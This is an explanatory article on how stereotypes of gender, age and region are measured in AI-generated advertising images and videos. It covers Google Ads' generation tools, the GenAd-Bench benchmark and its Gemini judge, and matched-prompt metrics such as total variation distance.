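# Stereotypes in AI-generated advertising images and videos: how gender, age and regional bias are measured

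## What counts as a stereotype in a generated advertisement?

An AI-generated advertisement is one whose pictures or video come from a machine-learning model instead of a camera or an illustrator. Someone at the company or its agency types a prompt, which is a description of the scene, such as a woman driving a small red car through a city. The model, called a generator, then produces either stills (text-to-image) or a clip of a few seconds (text-to-video). No prompt specifies every detail, so the generator fills in the rest. In this example, that includes the driver's age, her clothes, whether a child sits in the back and what the street looks like.

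A stereotype is a widely shared belief about what members of a group are like or what they do, such as that women clean, that old people are frail, or that African towns are poor. One picture of a woman cleaning doesn't show that a generator follows a stereotype, but if nearly every cleaning picture it produces has a woman in it, the output matches the belief, and the same pattern will appear in the advertisements of businesses that use the generator.

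### From prompt to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to a very large collection of captioned pictures and train a neural network to remove it, using the captions as a guide. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time to fit the prompt, until a clean image remains. Video generators can do this for many frames at once, which helps keep a person's appearance consistent from the first frame to the last. Other generators build a picture piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from the likely options.

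Both designs involve chance. A different starting noise or a different draw produces a different picture, so twenty runs of one prompt can show twenty different people. The proportions of different kinds of people vary less than the individual pictures, but they only become visible over many runs. They depend on the training pictures and any adjustments the developer made after training.

### Generation inside Google Ads

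Google Ads, through which businesses buy advertising space from Google, includes generators of this kind. In February 2025, Google began letting advertisers use its image tool to generate adults, including their faces, from text prompts, as Naresh (2025) announced in *New creative updates to help advertisers generate lifestyle imagery*. Google still did not allow images of minors, politicians, celebrities or brand-named products.

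The announcement gives two example prompts for a cooking school, which illustrate a distinction central to most of the research. "Person cooking" is an open prompt. It names no gender, age or region, so the generator determines who appears in the picture. "Middle-aged man chopping carrots" is a specified prompt because it states who the person should be. Naresh suggests that advertisers who dislike the first results should add details such as age, gender, race, ethnicity and nationality.

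Real prompts often specify some traits of the people shown and leave others open. In Practical Ecommerce's *AI Creative Tools in Google Ads*, an advertiser tries a prompt for cushioned socks that includes "people in action with the socks", which leaves gender, age and region open. Another prompt, for a T-shirt, features "a man wearing this shirt", which specifies gender but leaves age and region to the generator.

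Google has since expanded these tools. According to Google's *About Asset studio*, the creative workspace in Google Ads now runs on the image model Nano Banana Pro and can add people and usage scenes to an advertiser's product photograph. In May 2026, Google's *Asset Studio is entering a new era of AI-powered creativity* (2026) described a system that produces a range of finished material from an advertiser's marketing brief, brand guidelines and website. PPC Land's *Demand Gen gains 30% in conversions on Google's own internal test data* dates the general release of video creation, from storyboard to finished clip, to August 2026. Google still restricts generated people to adults, according to its help pages. It lets advertisers write their own prompts only if their accounts have run advertisements for at least 30 days, have a clean policy record and stay out of sensitive fields such as politics.

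Some advertisers never write a prompt, because Google also suggests images automatically, based on the campaign's text or the page the advertisement links to. Those who do write one can press a "Refine" button, and an AI then rewrites the prompt with added detail, according to Google's *Use prompt assistance in AI image editor*. In its example, the AI adds a crackling fireplace, plush armchairs and well-worn books to a request for a cozy living room. The advertiser can accept, edit or undo the new wording. The production pipeline is the generator together with everything around it, including any language model that writes or rewrites prompts and any step that selects among outputs. A detail about a person can enter at any of these points, so a researcher who sends prompts straight to the generator tests only one part of the pipeline.

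Google leaves the last check to the advertiser, who approves every image. UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* reports that 88% of UK advertising and media agencies use generative AI, but only 51% of marketers have humans test AI-made material before release. Even a careful reviewer sees only a few pictures for one campaign, and a woman with a mop looks ordinary in such a small set.

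### Missing, miscast or replaced

Suppose a company sells a floor cleaner and has a generator make 100 pictures from the open prompt "a person mopping a kitchen floor". Women appear in 92 of them, nearly all about thirty years old, and there are almost no old people of either sex. A generator's default depiction is the mix of people it produces from open prompts. Whether 92 is too many depends on the reference distribution, which is the mix of people the auditor compares the output with. Women are overrepresented by 42 percentage points if the reference is equal shares of men and women, but by 22 points if it is a household survey showing that women do 70% of the mopping. The auditor has to choose a reference, and that choice is partly a moral judgment about whether advertising should mirror present habits.

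The company then writes two prompts that differ in a single word, one with a man and one with a woman holding the floor cleaner in a kitchen, and runs each 50 times. Researchers call such prompts a matched pair. Every picture shows the gender named in its prompt, so men and women appear equally often. But the women kneel in aprons and scrub, while the men stand in ironed shirts and hold the bottle up to the viewer. Counting men and women will not detect this portrayal difference, which is a difference in role, clothing, pose, setting or object between depictions of different groups.

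The company's next prompt is for a seventy-year-old man mopping the floor. The man looks about seventy in 60 of 100 pictures and about forty-five in the other 40. Prompt compliance, or how often the output shows the gender, age or region stated in the prompt, is 100% for gender and 60% for age. (An observer has to judge by appearance, since the depicted man has no actual age.) Poor compliance can simply mean that the generator is bad at following prompts. It becomes evidence of stereotyping when failures are more common for one group than another, for example if the same prompt with a woman yields a seventy-year-old in 95 of 100 pictures.

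A generator can do well in one of these respects and badly in the others, so a single bias score can mislead. What a test can measure also depends on its prompts. *Co-Director* (2026) introduced GenAd-Bench, an advertising benchmark that pairs each product with a stereotypical and an unconventional audience, both stated in the prompt. Default depiction can be measured only when the prompt doesn't specify what kind of person to show.

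### Stereotypes in human-made advertising

The stereotype of women as homemakers predates AI generators. The *Gender in Advertising 2025 Report* (2025) from CreativeX, which sells advertising analytics to brands, found that 71% of the women in 2024 advertisements appeared in domestic or family settings. Only 20% appeared in professional or leadership settings, according to EMARKETER's *Women's portrayal in advertising is worsening*, and in the United States the figures were 95% in domestic or family settings and 3.3% in professional or leadership ones.

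Older women made up only 1.2% of all women shown. MediaPost's *Older Women Vanish From Advertising As Age Representation Plummets* gives the cut-off as 60 years and reports that 94% of these older women were in domestic or family settings, with none in physical roles such as sport. They were both rarely shown and mostly limited to a narrow role, and an audit that looked at age and gender separately could miss how strong the combined effect is.

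CreativeX's *Women drive the economy but are still overlooked in advertising* covers 940,000 advertisements with $5.9 billion of media spending behind them. The same post says brands cannot set targets without data on the current state of play, and CreativeX sells that sort of data. This commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the numbers, but the comparison between years does not hold up. EMARKETER's summary of the 2025 report gives the domestic share for 2023 as 67%, while an earlier CreativeX report on about 32,000 advertisements, described in LBB's *Women of Colour and Older Women Nearly Invisible in Ads in 2023*, gives 30% for the same year. The samples differed, and the definition of a domestic setting may have differed too. The 71% is therefore best read as a description of CreativeX's 2024 sample. CreativeX's published summary also gives no matching figure for men, so readers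 cannot tell how much of the 71% comes from gender and how much from the number of advertisements for household goods.

The advertising industry has been shifting its attention from how often groups appear in ads to the roles they play. The Geena Davis Institute's *Inclusive Marketing Faces New Pressure in the Age of AI* reports this shift in its account of a 2026 review by the Unstereotype Alliance, an industry initiative against stereotypes in advertising. The review also found persistent gaps for older adults.

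Academic work is more useful for directly comparing how men and women look in advertisements. In *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) analysed 14,184 advertising images that contain a person. They had GPT-4 with Vision, a language model that can also process images, describe each portrayal in a few words, then grouped the descriptions by keyword. "Seductive" portrayals made up 7.4% of the advertisements with women and 0.4% of those with men. Women more often appeared with the whole body in view, while men more often appeared with only the face or upper body showing. This difference matters because earlier experiments had found that viewers rate people in full-body pictures as less competent than people whose faces fill the frame. The images came from PittAd, an older collection that *The Face of Persuasion* (2025) also uses to compare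 the people in real and generated advertisements.

### Do such pictures change what viewers think?

AlDahoul and colleagues also ran five pre-registered survey experiments, each with 400 participants in the United States. In one, participants looked at eight bank advertisements and then estimated what share of bank employees are men. Those who had seen only men gave an average estimate of 68.8%, which was 7.7 percentage points higher than the 61.1% average among those who had seen equal numbers of men and women.

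Participants answered the question straight after seeing the pictures, so the experiment does not show how long the change lasts. In a companion experiment, participants who saw a racially mixed set of luxury watch advertisements gave higher estimates of the share of rich households among Black, Asian and Latinx people than those who saw an all-White set, but they also gave higher estimates for White people. So not all of the change in such answers reflects who was in the pictures. The experiments varied race, gender and clothing, so they do not show whether pictures of old people or of particular regions have the same effect.

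Broader reviews have similar findings. *Gender Stereotypes in a Children's Television Program* cites a meta-analysis by Appel and Weber of stereotypes in mass media, including advertisements. The meta-analysis found a negative effect of 0.38 standard deviations on members of the stereotyped group and a positive effect of 0.17 on people outside it. *The impact of advertising on women's self-perception* (Dai, Zhu and Guo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies and linked idealised and stereotyped portrayals to body dissatisfaction and self-objectification, the habit of viewing one's own body as an outsider would. The review summarised the studies in words rather than pooling their results into one estimate, so it is better evidence that a link exists than of how large the link is.

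Nearly all of this concerns pictures that people made. Generated pictures can plausibly affect viewers in the same way, and *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* points out that viewers can be affected without using a generator themselves, because they see its output in advertisements, videos and presentations.

### The British rule on harmful stereotypes

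Because of concern about such effects, the United Kingdom's advertising codes have prohibited "gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence" since 2019. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) interprets the codes for advertisers, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces them. The ASA's *Ban on harmful gender stereotypes in ads comes into force* states that the rule does not ban all gender stereotypes, because the evidence does not show that they always do harm.

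The test is how an advertisement presents a role. CAP's *Advertising guidance on depicting gender stereotypes likely to cause harm* allows an advertisement to show a woman cleaning the house or a man doing DIY, but not to suggest that the role always belongs to one gender, that it is the only option for that gender, or that the other gender never takes it on. An advertisement would probably break this rule if it showed a man putting his feet up while a woman alone has to clear away the family's mess, or a woman failing to park a car because she is a woman.

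The ASA considers each advertisement as a whole and in context, tends to take the viewpoint of the group in question, and is unlikely to accept humour as an excuse. It still applies the rule. Its *International Women's Day 2026* (2026) cites an advertisement that the ASA faulted because the line "even women can weld well" implied that women are worse at mechanical work.

The rule is narrow when applied to the floor-cleaner example. It covers gender stereotypes, and the guidance on it mentions stereotypes of age, race or disability as factors that can make a gender stereotype worse. The guidance expressly permits advertisements that show only one gender, so the absence of men does not breach the rule. The ASA also judges each advertisement separately. If a generator puts a woman in 92 of 100 mopping pictures, the ASA could examine all 92 and find each acceptable, because an advertisement may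 show a woman mopping a floor. Auditors of generators therefore use a broader definition. They count as stereotyping any systematic tilt in the output that matches a familiar belief about a group, whether or not any single picture would offend or harm anyone. To find such a tilt, they need many pictures from carefully planned prompts.

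## How does an advertising benchmark build and score a balanced prompt set?

GenAd-Bench consists of 400 prompts for video advertisements, each of which states the gender, age and location of the intended audience. Researchers at Google introduced it in April 2026 together with Co-Director, a system in which several AI agents plan, produce and revise a short advertisement. They wanted to compare Co-Director with other systems, and a set of prompts aimed mostly at young European women would have favoured any system that is good at making advertisements for that audience. Although they did not design the benchmark to measure stereotypes, *Co-Director* describes the prompts and scoring in enough detail for a reader to work out which questions about stereotypes such a set can answer.

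### Building the 400 prompts

The team first used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model that can also process images and video, to invent 50 brands with four products each. The products had to range from small consumer goods to industrial equipment and intangibles such as software subscriptions. They fall into 24 categories. Home goods is the largest, with 24 products, while baby products and logistics have four each.

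Gemini then described two audiences for each of the 200 products, making 400 scenarios. The "stereotypical" audience is one that traditional marketing would target, and the "unconventional" audience goes against that expectation.

Nano Banana Pro, an image model, drew a logo for every brand and a reference picture of every product. The team checked and corrected all the logos by hand, and regenerated about 15% of the product pictures because the logo was badly placed, the object made no sense or the design was too close to a real product. Gemini, a language model, generated the audiences, so "stereotypical" here refers to marketing clichés as the model produced them, which may not match what consumers believe.

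Each scenario ends up as a "six-point prompt" that gives the brand, the product and the audience's gender, age, location and interest. Two of the published prompts contain the following:

| | Grault-Heel | Con-Kibble |
|---|---|---|
| Type of audience | stereotypical | unconventional |
| Brand | Grault Design | Consectetur Co |
| Product | high-heeled footwear for performance or social events | dry pellets of dog food |
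| Gender and role | female partygoers | male officers |
| Age | 18–24 | 18–24 |
| Location | Ibiza, Spain | Brussels, Belgium |
| Interest | partying and glamour in nightclubs | K9 unit nutrition in police stations |

In the benchmark, each of these is a single sentence. The brand and product come first, then the word "targeting" and the audience.

A GenAd-Bench prompt states whom the advertisement is for but leaves open who appears in it. An advertisement for Grault-Heel would most obviously show young women in a nightclub, but one for Con-Kibble could show only a dog and a bowl and still be aimed at male police officers. To check the people on screen against the prompt, an observer therefore has to assume that they should resemble the audience, which isn't necessary with a prompt such as "middle-aged man chopping carrots".

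The prompts also contain much more than gender and age. Words such as "partygoers", "glamour" and "nightclubs" already suggest a certain kind of woman in a certain kind of dress. A generator that responds with sequins and neon light is following the prompt, so that one video doesn't show what it would have produced from the word "female" alone.

### Why the brands are fictional

Video benchmarks often rely on short, generic prompts, such as a dog running on grass, or on well-known things that models have seen many times in training. A generator asked to advertise a famous brand of trainers could imitate the brand's past campaigns. It can't do that for an invented brand such as Grault Design, which has none. The team took many of its invented names from the placeholder words that programmers use in example code, such as Foo, Qux and Xyzzy, and from the dummy Latin text that designers use to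 fill a page.

The invented brands have no advertising history, but a generator still applies what it has learned about who uses each product. This suits a study of stereotypes because researchers want to measure the association between, for example, high heels and women without the influence of one shoe company's advertising. A few of the names (EveFoo, BobBaz and FredBaz) contain first names that suggest a gender, but the male-audience and female-audience prompts for a product use the same brand name, so both contain the hint.

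The team split the 400 scenarios into two halves. It used one half, the "hillclimbing set", to tune Co-Director, and took all published scores from the other, the "validation set". Without this split, a high score could mean that the developers had adjusted the system until it did well on those particular prompts. Of the 200 validation scenarios, 160 involve product types that also appear in the tuning half. The other 40 come from industries that the tuning half lacks, such as pets and jewellery.

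The products in the larger group are new to the system, but most of the brands are not, although *Co-Director* describes them as new too. The validation set contains 100 products from 45 brands. Those brands have 180 products in total, so the other 80 must be in the tuning half. This matters little for questions about gender, because both prompts for a product always stay in the same half, which preserves the balance between men and women.

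### Balance on each attribute and balance on combinations

GenAd-Bench gives each product one male and one female target audience, for a total of 200 each. The team spread the scenarios evenly across four age brackets (18–24, 25–34, 35–50, and 50 and over), but not across regions. The prompts name 183 different locations, but 158 of the 400 scenarios are in Europe and 108 are in Asia, which here includes the Middle East. The other four continents share the remaining 134. An equal split would give each continent about 67. The team chose the uneven split because it considered Europe and Asia the most diverse consumer markets.

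The stated reason for all this balancing is to keep a system from scoring well by exploiting biases it picked up in training. Take a generator that puts a woman in her early twenties in every advertisement. It would match the requested gender half the time and the requested age a quarter of the time. How often it would match both depends on how many prompts ask for women aged 18–24, and the separate totals for gender and age do not settle that. Both of the following hypothetical sets have 200 women, 200 men and 100 people in each age bracket:

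| | 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–50 | 50+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even set: women | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Even set: men | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Lopsided set: women | 80 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 200 |
| Lopsided set: men | 20 | 30 | 70 | 80 | 200 |

Statisticians call a set marginally balanced if the values of each attribute appear equally often, and jointly balanced if every combination of those values appears equally often. The lopsided set is marginally but not jointly balanced. The generator that always shows a young woman would match both gender and age for 12.5% of the prompts in the even set and 20% in the lopsided one.

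The lopsided set can also produce a gender gap when the generator treats men and women the same. Suppose a generator scores 80 out of 100 on every audience under 50 and 60 on every audience over 50, regardless of gender. In the even set, men and women both average 75. In the lopsided set, women average 78 and men 72, because more of the men are over 50. Someone who looked only at the averages would report that the generator does worse with men, when it actually does worse with older audiences.

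The lopsided set can also hide a real bias. In CreativeX's sample of human-made advertisements, older women were scarce and mostly shown at home. Testing whether generators repeat this pattern would require many prompts for older women, but only 20 of the lopsided set's 400 prompts are for them.

The published statistics for GenAd-Bench count gender, age and region separately. They show that gender and age are each balanced overall, but not whether combinations of the three attributes are balanced. They also omit the number of women among the stereotypical audiences. If that number were 130, the unconventional audiences would include 70 women and 130 men, because the two audiences for each product have opposite genders. The totals would still be 200 women and 200 men, but a generator that performs poorly in unusual settings would appear to do better with women.

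Even if the prompts were perfectly balanced across gender, age and continent together, there would be few for each combination. Two genders, four age brackets and six continents make 48 combinations, so 400 scenarios would give about eight per combination, and the 200 validation scenarios about four. The actual scenarios are concentrated in Europe and Asia. If the validation half has the same regional mix as the whole, each combination of gender and age has about ten scenarios in Europe, seven in Asia and two on each of the other continents.

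Averages over two or four videos are very unstable. The published tables give only averages, but if we assume that individual videos typically score about 15 points from their mean, the margin of error is about 2 points for an average over 200 videos, about 15 for four and about 21 for two. The validation set is large enough to compare 100 male with 100 female audiences, but not to support a claim about older women in South America.

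Running each prompt many times would only partly help. Repetition averages out the generator's randomness, but if a group's only two prompts happen to be about a forklift and a perfume, a hundred runs of each will still cover only those two products. Thirty separate scenarios for each of the 48 combinations would require 1,440 prompts, 3.6 times the present set.

### Do the two prompts for a product form a matched pair?

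*Co-Director* describes the two scenarios for each product as inverting the demographic targets and concludes that this neutralises gender bias at the product level. Gender always changes between the two prompts, but they form a matched pair only if nothing else does. Checking whether age, location and interest also change would require the full list of prompts, and in June 2026 the project page still marked the data as "Coming Soon".

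The published examples suggest that the benchmark often makes an audience unconventional partly by changing its job and surroundings. Con-Kibble, a dog food, is advertised to police officers at a station, while a glue appears in a high-tech workspace and a pillow in a library. If the stereotypical version of the Con-Kibble prompt were aimed at a woman with a pet at home, any competent generator would make two very different videos, whether or not it had a gender bias. The researcher could not tell how much of the difference came from replacing a woman with a man and how much from replacing a living room with a police station.

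If a shoe's stereotypical audience is female, its unconventional audience must be male, so a worse video for the man could mean that the generator handles either men or unconventional scenarios poorly. Comparing results across all 200 products can separate these explanations, provided that the stereotypical audiences include a fair number of each gender. Both genders do appear. The stereotypical customer for Corge-Top, a sports shirt, is a male weightlifter on Australia's Gold Coast, while the one for Grault-Clutch, a handbag, is a woman on her way to the Bolshoi Theatre in Moscow. Someone with the full data could therefore compare women and men in both stereotypical and unconventional scenarios, but the published scores combine all four groups.

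### The Demographic Alignment score

Gemini 3 Pro grades each generated video. It receives the logo, the product picture, the six-point prompt and the video, and gives four scores from 0 to 100, for fidelity to the logo and product, demographic alignment, marketing appeal and visual quality. It must write a sentence or two of reasoning before each score.

The Demographic Alignment score covers gender, age, location and interest together. Its rubric includes "highly tailored casting" as a criterion, but covers place, light and mood in more detail. A video gains points for recognisable local architecture or weather, such as dappled sunlight in Marrakech or soft Scandinavian daylight. It loses points for generic surroundings, such as a wood where the prompt named a city, and for flat studio lighting. On the accompanying scale, generic locations score 40 to 59, a complete failure to address the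 audience scores 20 to 39, and a complete mismatch scores below 20.

The rubric assigns no weights to the four attributes, and the wrong gender or age does not cap the score. If an advertisement for Grault-Heel shows a fifty-year-old woman in a convincing Ibiza nightclub, the score depends on how much weight Gemini gives her age relative to the setting. An image could score 70 because it shows the right person in a bland room or the wrong person in the right street. The score is therefore a poor measure of prompt compliance for gender or age, even though both go into it.

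The rubric works less well as a measure of stereotyping. A video scores higher when its setting captures the audience's "specific lifestyle aesthetic", as judged by Gemini, and lower when it looks generic. If two versions of the Grault-Heel advertisement show equally young women, the rubric favours one with glitter and champagne over one with friends in ordinary clothes walking to a bar. A generator could raise its score by making every group look more stereotypical, so a high score is not evidence that stereotypes are absent.

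### How the systems scored

Stand-alone generators such as Google's Veo 3.1 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 Omni received the six-point prompt with a short instruction to make an advertisement and keep the last second for the logo. AniMaker and MovieAgent, two older multi-agent systems, need a script with separate scenes, so Gemini 3 Pro expanded the prompt into a script and Veo 3.1 produced the video. Co-Director also uses Gemini for planning and Veo 3.1 for video generation, but it critiques and revises its own storyline and still images and tries four creative directions before settling on a 12-second video.

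Human raters scored six of the systems on the same dimension:

| System | Demographic Alignment, model judge (0–100) | Demographic Alignment, human raters (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Director | 91.4 | 4.41 |
| AniMaker | 81.3 | 3.71 |
| MovieAgent | 81.3 | 4.06 |
| Veo 3.1 | 80.8 | 4.20 |
| Wan 2.6 | 71.5 | 3.65 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 70.3 | 4.13 |

The model judge alone scored three more systems: the commercial services HeyGen (59.3) and Creatify (16.2), and the open-source model LTX-2.3 (56.0). HeyGen and Creatify mostly produce a presenter talking to the camera, with text and pictures laid over the video. This format leaves little room for settings such as Moscow in drizzle or a golf course in Panama, so their low scores may reflect the lack of scenery as much as the choice of presenter.

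### How well the judge agrees with people

To test the model judge, the team took 50 scenarios and had five people rate each video from 1 to 5. It then compared the agreement among the people with the agreement between people and judge. For Demographic Alignment it found:

| Measure | What it captures | Among people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | agreement beyond chance across all raters (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.641 | 0.592 |
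| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance between two raters | 0.523 | 0.438 |
| Pearson correlation | how closely scores rise and fall together | 0.751 | 0.647 |
| Spearman correlation | how similar the rankings of videos are | 0.617 | 0.512 |
| Mean absolute error | average distance in points on the 1–5 scale | 0.548 | 0.770 |

*Co-Director* treats agreement among people as the most one can expect from a judge, and Gemini does fairly well by that standard. But the standard is low. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.8 and to discard data below about 0.667, and the human raters' alpha is below both thresholds. Low agreement is unsurprising when the question is as broad as whether a video suits its audience, since one rater may be thinking of the actor's age and another of the buildings.

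The average error of 0.77 is also about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the six systems, which is 0.76 points according to the human raters. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 50 videos, but errors that consistently favour one kind of video would not, and the ranking of the systems gives some reason to suspect errors of this kind.

The judge and the people both rank Co-Director first. The other five systems form ten pairs, one of which the judge scores as a tie. In the remaining nine, the judge and the people agree on the better system only four times. The judge ranks Kling last, 10.5 points behind Veo 3.1, while the people rank it third, just 0.07 points behind Veo 3.1. AniMaker is joint second for the judge but fifth for the people.

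Some of these reversals could be chance, because the judge scored 200 scenarios and the human raters only 50, and several of the gaps are tiny. AniMaker's fall is less likely to be chance, since the raters placed it about half a point below Veo 3.1 on a five-point scale. Poor visual quality cannot fully explain its low rating, because the raters scored MovieAgent even lower on visual quality (2.31, compared with 2.50 for AniMaker) and still rated its demographic alignment at 4.06.

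AniMaker uses the same generator as plain Veo 3.1 but adds a script and a team of agents. These additions make the videos suit their audiences very slightly better according to the model judge's scores, but clearly worse according to people. A researcher who tested a production pipeline with the judge alone would get the direction of the effect wrong.

The raters in the human study gave an overall opinion on demographic alignment, so the study does not test whether Gemini correctly identifies a depicted person's gender or age. Nobody published a comparison of Gemini's judgments of gender or age with people's. A model could agree well with people about scenery and still regularly mistake sixty-year-olds for forty-year-olds.

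### Gemini as writer, director and judge

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the scenarios, plans the advertisements within Co-Director and grades the results. It also wrote the scripts for AniMaker and MovieAgent. If its output stereotypes female office workers in Mumbai, for example, that stereotype can appear in both the scenario and the storyline, and then raise the score of a video that matches it. No stage would flag the problem, since the same stereotype affects them all.

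The published storylines give a small example of how a planning model narrows an audience. Gemini assigned the same age, 42, to a video editor in California, a camper in South Africa and the Gold Coast weightlifter, all from the 35–50 bracket. It made a golf caddie in Panama City, from the 18–24 bracket, 21 years old. Both ages are close to the middle of their bracket. Gemini also described the caddie as Latina, although the six points include no ethnicity, and specified Japanese women for a family car advertised in Osaka. These choices are plausible, but a set that covers a range of ages on paper may reach the video generator as a few repeated ages, and some of the people's traits come from the planning model's guesses about a place.

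Co-Director's lead in the table may be partly due to this arrangement too. With a single attempt and no optimisation, the basic pipeline scores 78.4 on Demographic Alignment, slightly less than Veo 3.1 on its own. Trying four random creative directions raises the score to 85.8, and Co-Director's full method of choosing directions raises it to 91.4. So the improvement over the plain generator comes from making several versions and having Gemini judge between them. In that internal review, Gemini is instructed to check whether settings reflect the audience's geography and situation, which is close to what the final score rewards. Over several rounds, such a system can get better at producing ads that Gemini scores highly, as well as ads that suit the audience.

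People also rated Co-Director above Veo 3.1, so its lead is not only a product of Gemini's scoring. The human margin was smaller, at 0.21 points, or about 5% of the scale's range, compared with 10.6 points, or nearly 11% of the range, for the Gemini judge. The two scales may not be equivalent, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the suspicion that part of the lead is specific to the judge.

### Whom other advertising benchmarks score

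Other benchmarks for AI-generated video advertisements mostly do not assess the people in them. *AdSpark* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents 220 test cases built from the product data of a major online retailer. Each case includes a product photograph and a plan for the scenes, style, shots and narration. The benchmark scores visual quality, product fidelity, adherence to instructions, coherence over time, audio and advertising effectiveness. The "subject" in its "subject consistency" measure is the product, which software cuts out of the video frames and compares with the photograph. Further measures cover the logo and the text on the packaging.

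A video might lose points for adherence to instructions if it showed a person of a different age than the plan described. But the benchmark has no separate dimension for who appears. Yang and colleagues also compare it with 14 earlier video-generation benchmarks on eight criteria, none of which is about the people shown.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Advertising Video Generation*, take the opposite approach to brands. Their AdCreation-Bench has 305 briefs for real products, since they want to know whether a system can look up a product and show it correctly. The main score is a weighted sum:

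PG-Score = 0.4 × visual correctness + 0.2 × text accuracy + 0.2 × selling point + 0.1 × shot design + 0.1 × aesthetics

Visual correctness means that the product looks like the real one. Images lose points if a rucksack has the wrong logo, but not if everyone who carries it is a white man in his thirties.

This is a missed opportunity, because the published example briefs describe the product but not its users. One asks for a silent ten-second video about a handheld camera and lists the technical details that must be right. In an audit, that would count as an open prompt, and 305 videos from such prompts would reveal a good deal about whom a system depicts by default. The planning agent that Li and colleagues trained is instructed to decide, from the product images it finds online, whether people should appear, and it may include hands and unidentifiable figures. In its published storyboards,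 a "creator's hand" holds the camera and an unidentifiable hiker sits beside the rucksack. The storyboards leave the hand's skin tone and the hiker's build to the video generator.

AdCreation-Bench addresses the problem of using one model in several roles by adding an independent judge. Li and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro both to reward their agent during training and to compute the PG-Score. For their second score, the Ad-Score, they used GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had no part in the training, to rate the whole advertisement from a viewer's perspective. With the video model MiniMax H3, their agent raised the PG-Score from 17.3 to 51.3 out of 100 and the Ad-Score from 2.72 to 4.70 out of 10. A judge from another company could also show how much of Co-Director's lead remains when Gemini isn't the judge.

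One dimension of the second score is purchase intent, for which GPT-6 Sol must answer as "a typical buyer of the product". The instruction doesn't specify the buyer's age, gender or country, so the model has to assume them. If it assumes a young man when rating a camera, the preferences it attributes to him affect the score without being recorded.

Creatify, which came last in the GenAd-Bench table, describes its own benchmark in *VideoAdAgent Bench v1*. The benchmark also uses fictional brands, and it tests whether a character stays the same from scene to scene. Because the system under test receives a reference picture of that character, it makes no casting choice that could reveal a bias. The company says it published all its briefs before it generated the first video.

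Of these projects, only *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions checking for stereotypes. It proposes a system that generates separate advertisements for each viewer, with a component called the Verifier that would review every video before release and reject or revise those with discriminatory or stereotypical language or visuals. The paper also introduces two small test sets, each with 50 users and 250 user-product pairings, but their scoring omits the Verifier's fairness check. Gemini 2.5 Flash rates how well a video matches the user's tastes in style and content, whether the product is right, how varied one user's advertisements are and, in one of the sets, how smoothly the advertisement fits into another video. The variety rating covers visual style, storytelling, subject matter and scenes, so a series with the same type of woman in every video could still score well.

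Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the check would be useful. When the system was given a user's viewing history, its score for matching the user's preferred style rose from 1.77 to 7.12 out of 10 for stand-alone advertisements. For advertisements inserted into another video, it rose from 3.97 to 8.56, but variety fell from 9.64 to 2.80. They also found that generators sometimes turn a general preference into a literal visual detail. For example, an Adidas advertisement for a user interested in Nike could contain shapes resembling Nike's swoosh. Their task definition allows the user information to include demographic data. A generator that treated "female, 62" as literally as "likes Nike" would produce a stereotype, and could still receive full marks for personalisation.

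## When prompts differ only in the person, what else changes in the picture?

To test how the word "women" changes an advertisement, a researcher can use a matched pair of prompts, such as "advertisement for a city bicycle for women" and "advertisement for a city bicycle for men". The generator makes many pictures from each prompt. People or a model then label the colours, objects, clothing, roles or settings in each picture, and the researcher compares how often each label occurs in the two sets.

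*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) generated 48 pictures for each prompt and for each altered version of it. Some researchers also start both pictures in a pair from the same random noise, so only the changed word can cause a difference between them. In GenAd-Bench's looser pairs, the audience's job and surroundings can change along with its gender, so a difference between the pictures cannot be attributed to gender alone.

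### Putting a number on the difference

Suppose a generator makes 50 pictures from each bicycle prompt, with these invented results:

| Colour of bicycle | For women | For men | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | 20 (40%) | 0 (0%) | 40 points |
| Black or grey | 8 (16%) | 27 (54%) | 38 points |
| White or cream | 8 (16%) | 2 (4%) | 12 points |
| Blue | 9 (18%) | 14 (28%) | 10 points |
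| Red | 5 (10%) | 7 (14%) | 4 points |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

TVD = ½ × (40 + 38 + 12 + 10 + 4) = 52 points, or 0.52

The sum is halved because changing one bicycle's colour changes two rows of the table. A distance of 0 means the two sets have the same mix of colours, and 1 means they have no colour in common. Here, 26 of the 50 women's bicycles would have to change colour to match the men's mix.

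The distance depends on the colour labels. If the labeller had counted pink as a shade of red, it would be 0.48. The distance also doesn't show which colours went with which gender. A generator that made every bicycle green for women and orange for men would score 1, although no common belief links those colours to gender. Researchers looking for stereotypes therefore have to report the table as well as the distance.

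Even if both prompts had the same colour mix (the average of the two columns), chance would produce an average distance of about 0.15 between two sets of 50 pictures, and about 0.24 between two sets of 20. *DefaultShift* (2026), which compares generators with faster versions of themselves, estimates this chance distance by repeatedly drawing two random samples from one generator's pictures and averaging the distance between them. It then subtracts that average from the measured distance. For the bicycles, that would leave about 0.37. *DefaultShift* notes that the correction is not exact, and here it subtracts too much, because chance adds little to a distance that is already large.

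### Objects made for a group of people

*When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to pictures without people. Its audit, SODA (Stereotyped Object Diagnostic Audit), covers eight objects: cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. For each object, one prompt is neutral, such as "car, one product only, no people", and nine others add an audience, such as "for women", "for elderly" or "for Asian people". Each of five generators (GPT Image-1, Imagen 4, Flux 2 Pro, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL) made 20 pictures from each prompt, or 8,000 in all.

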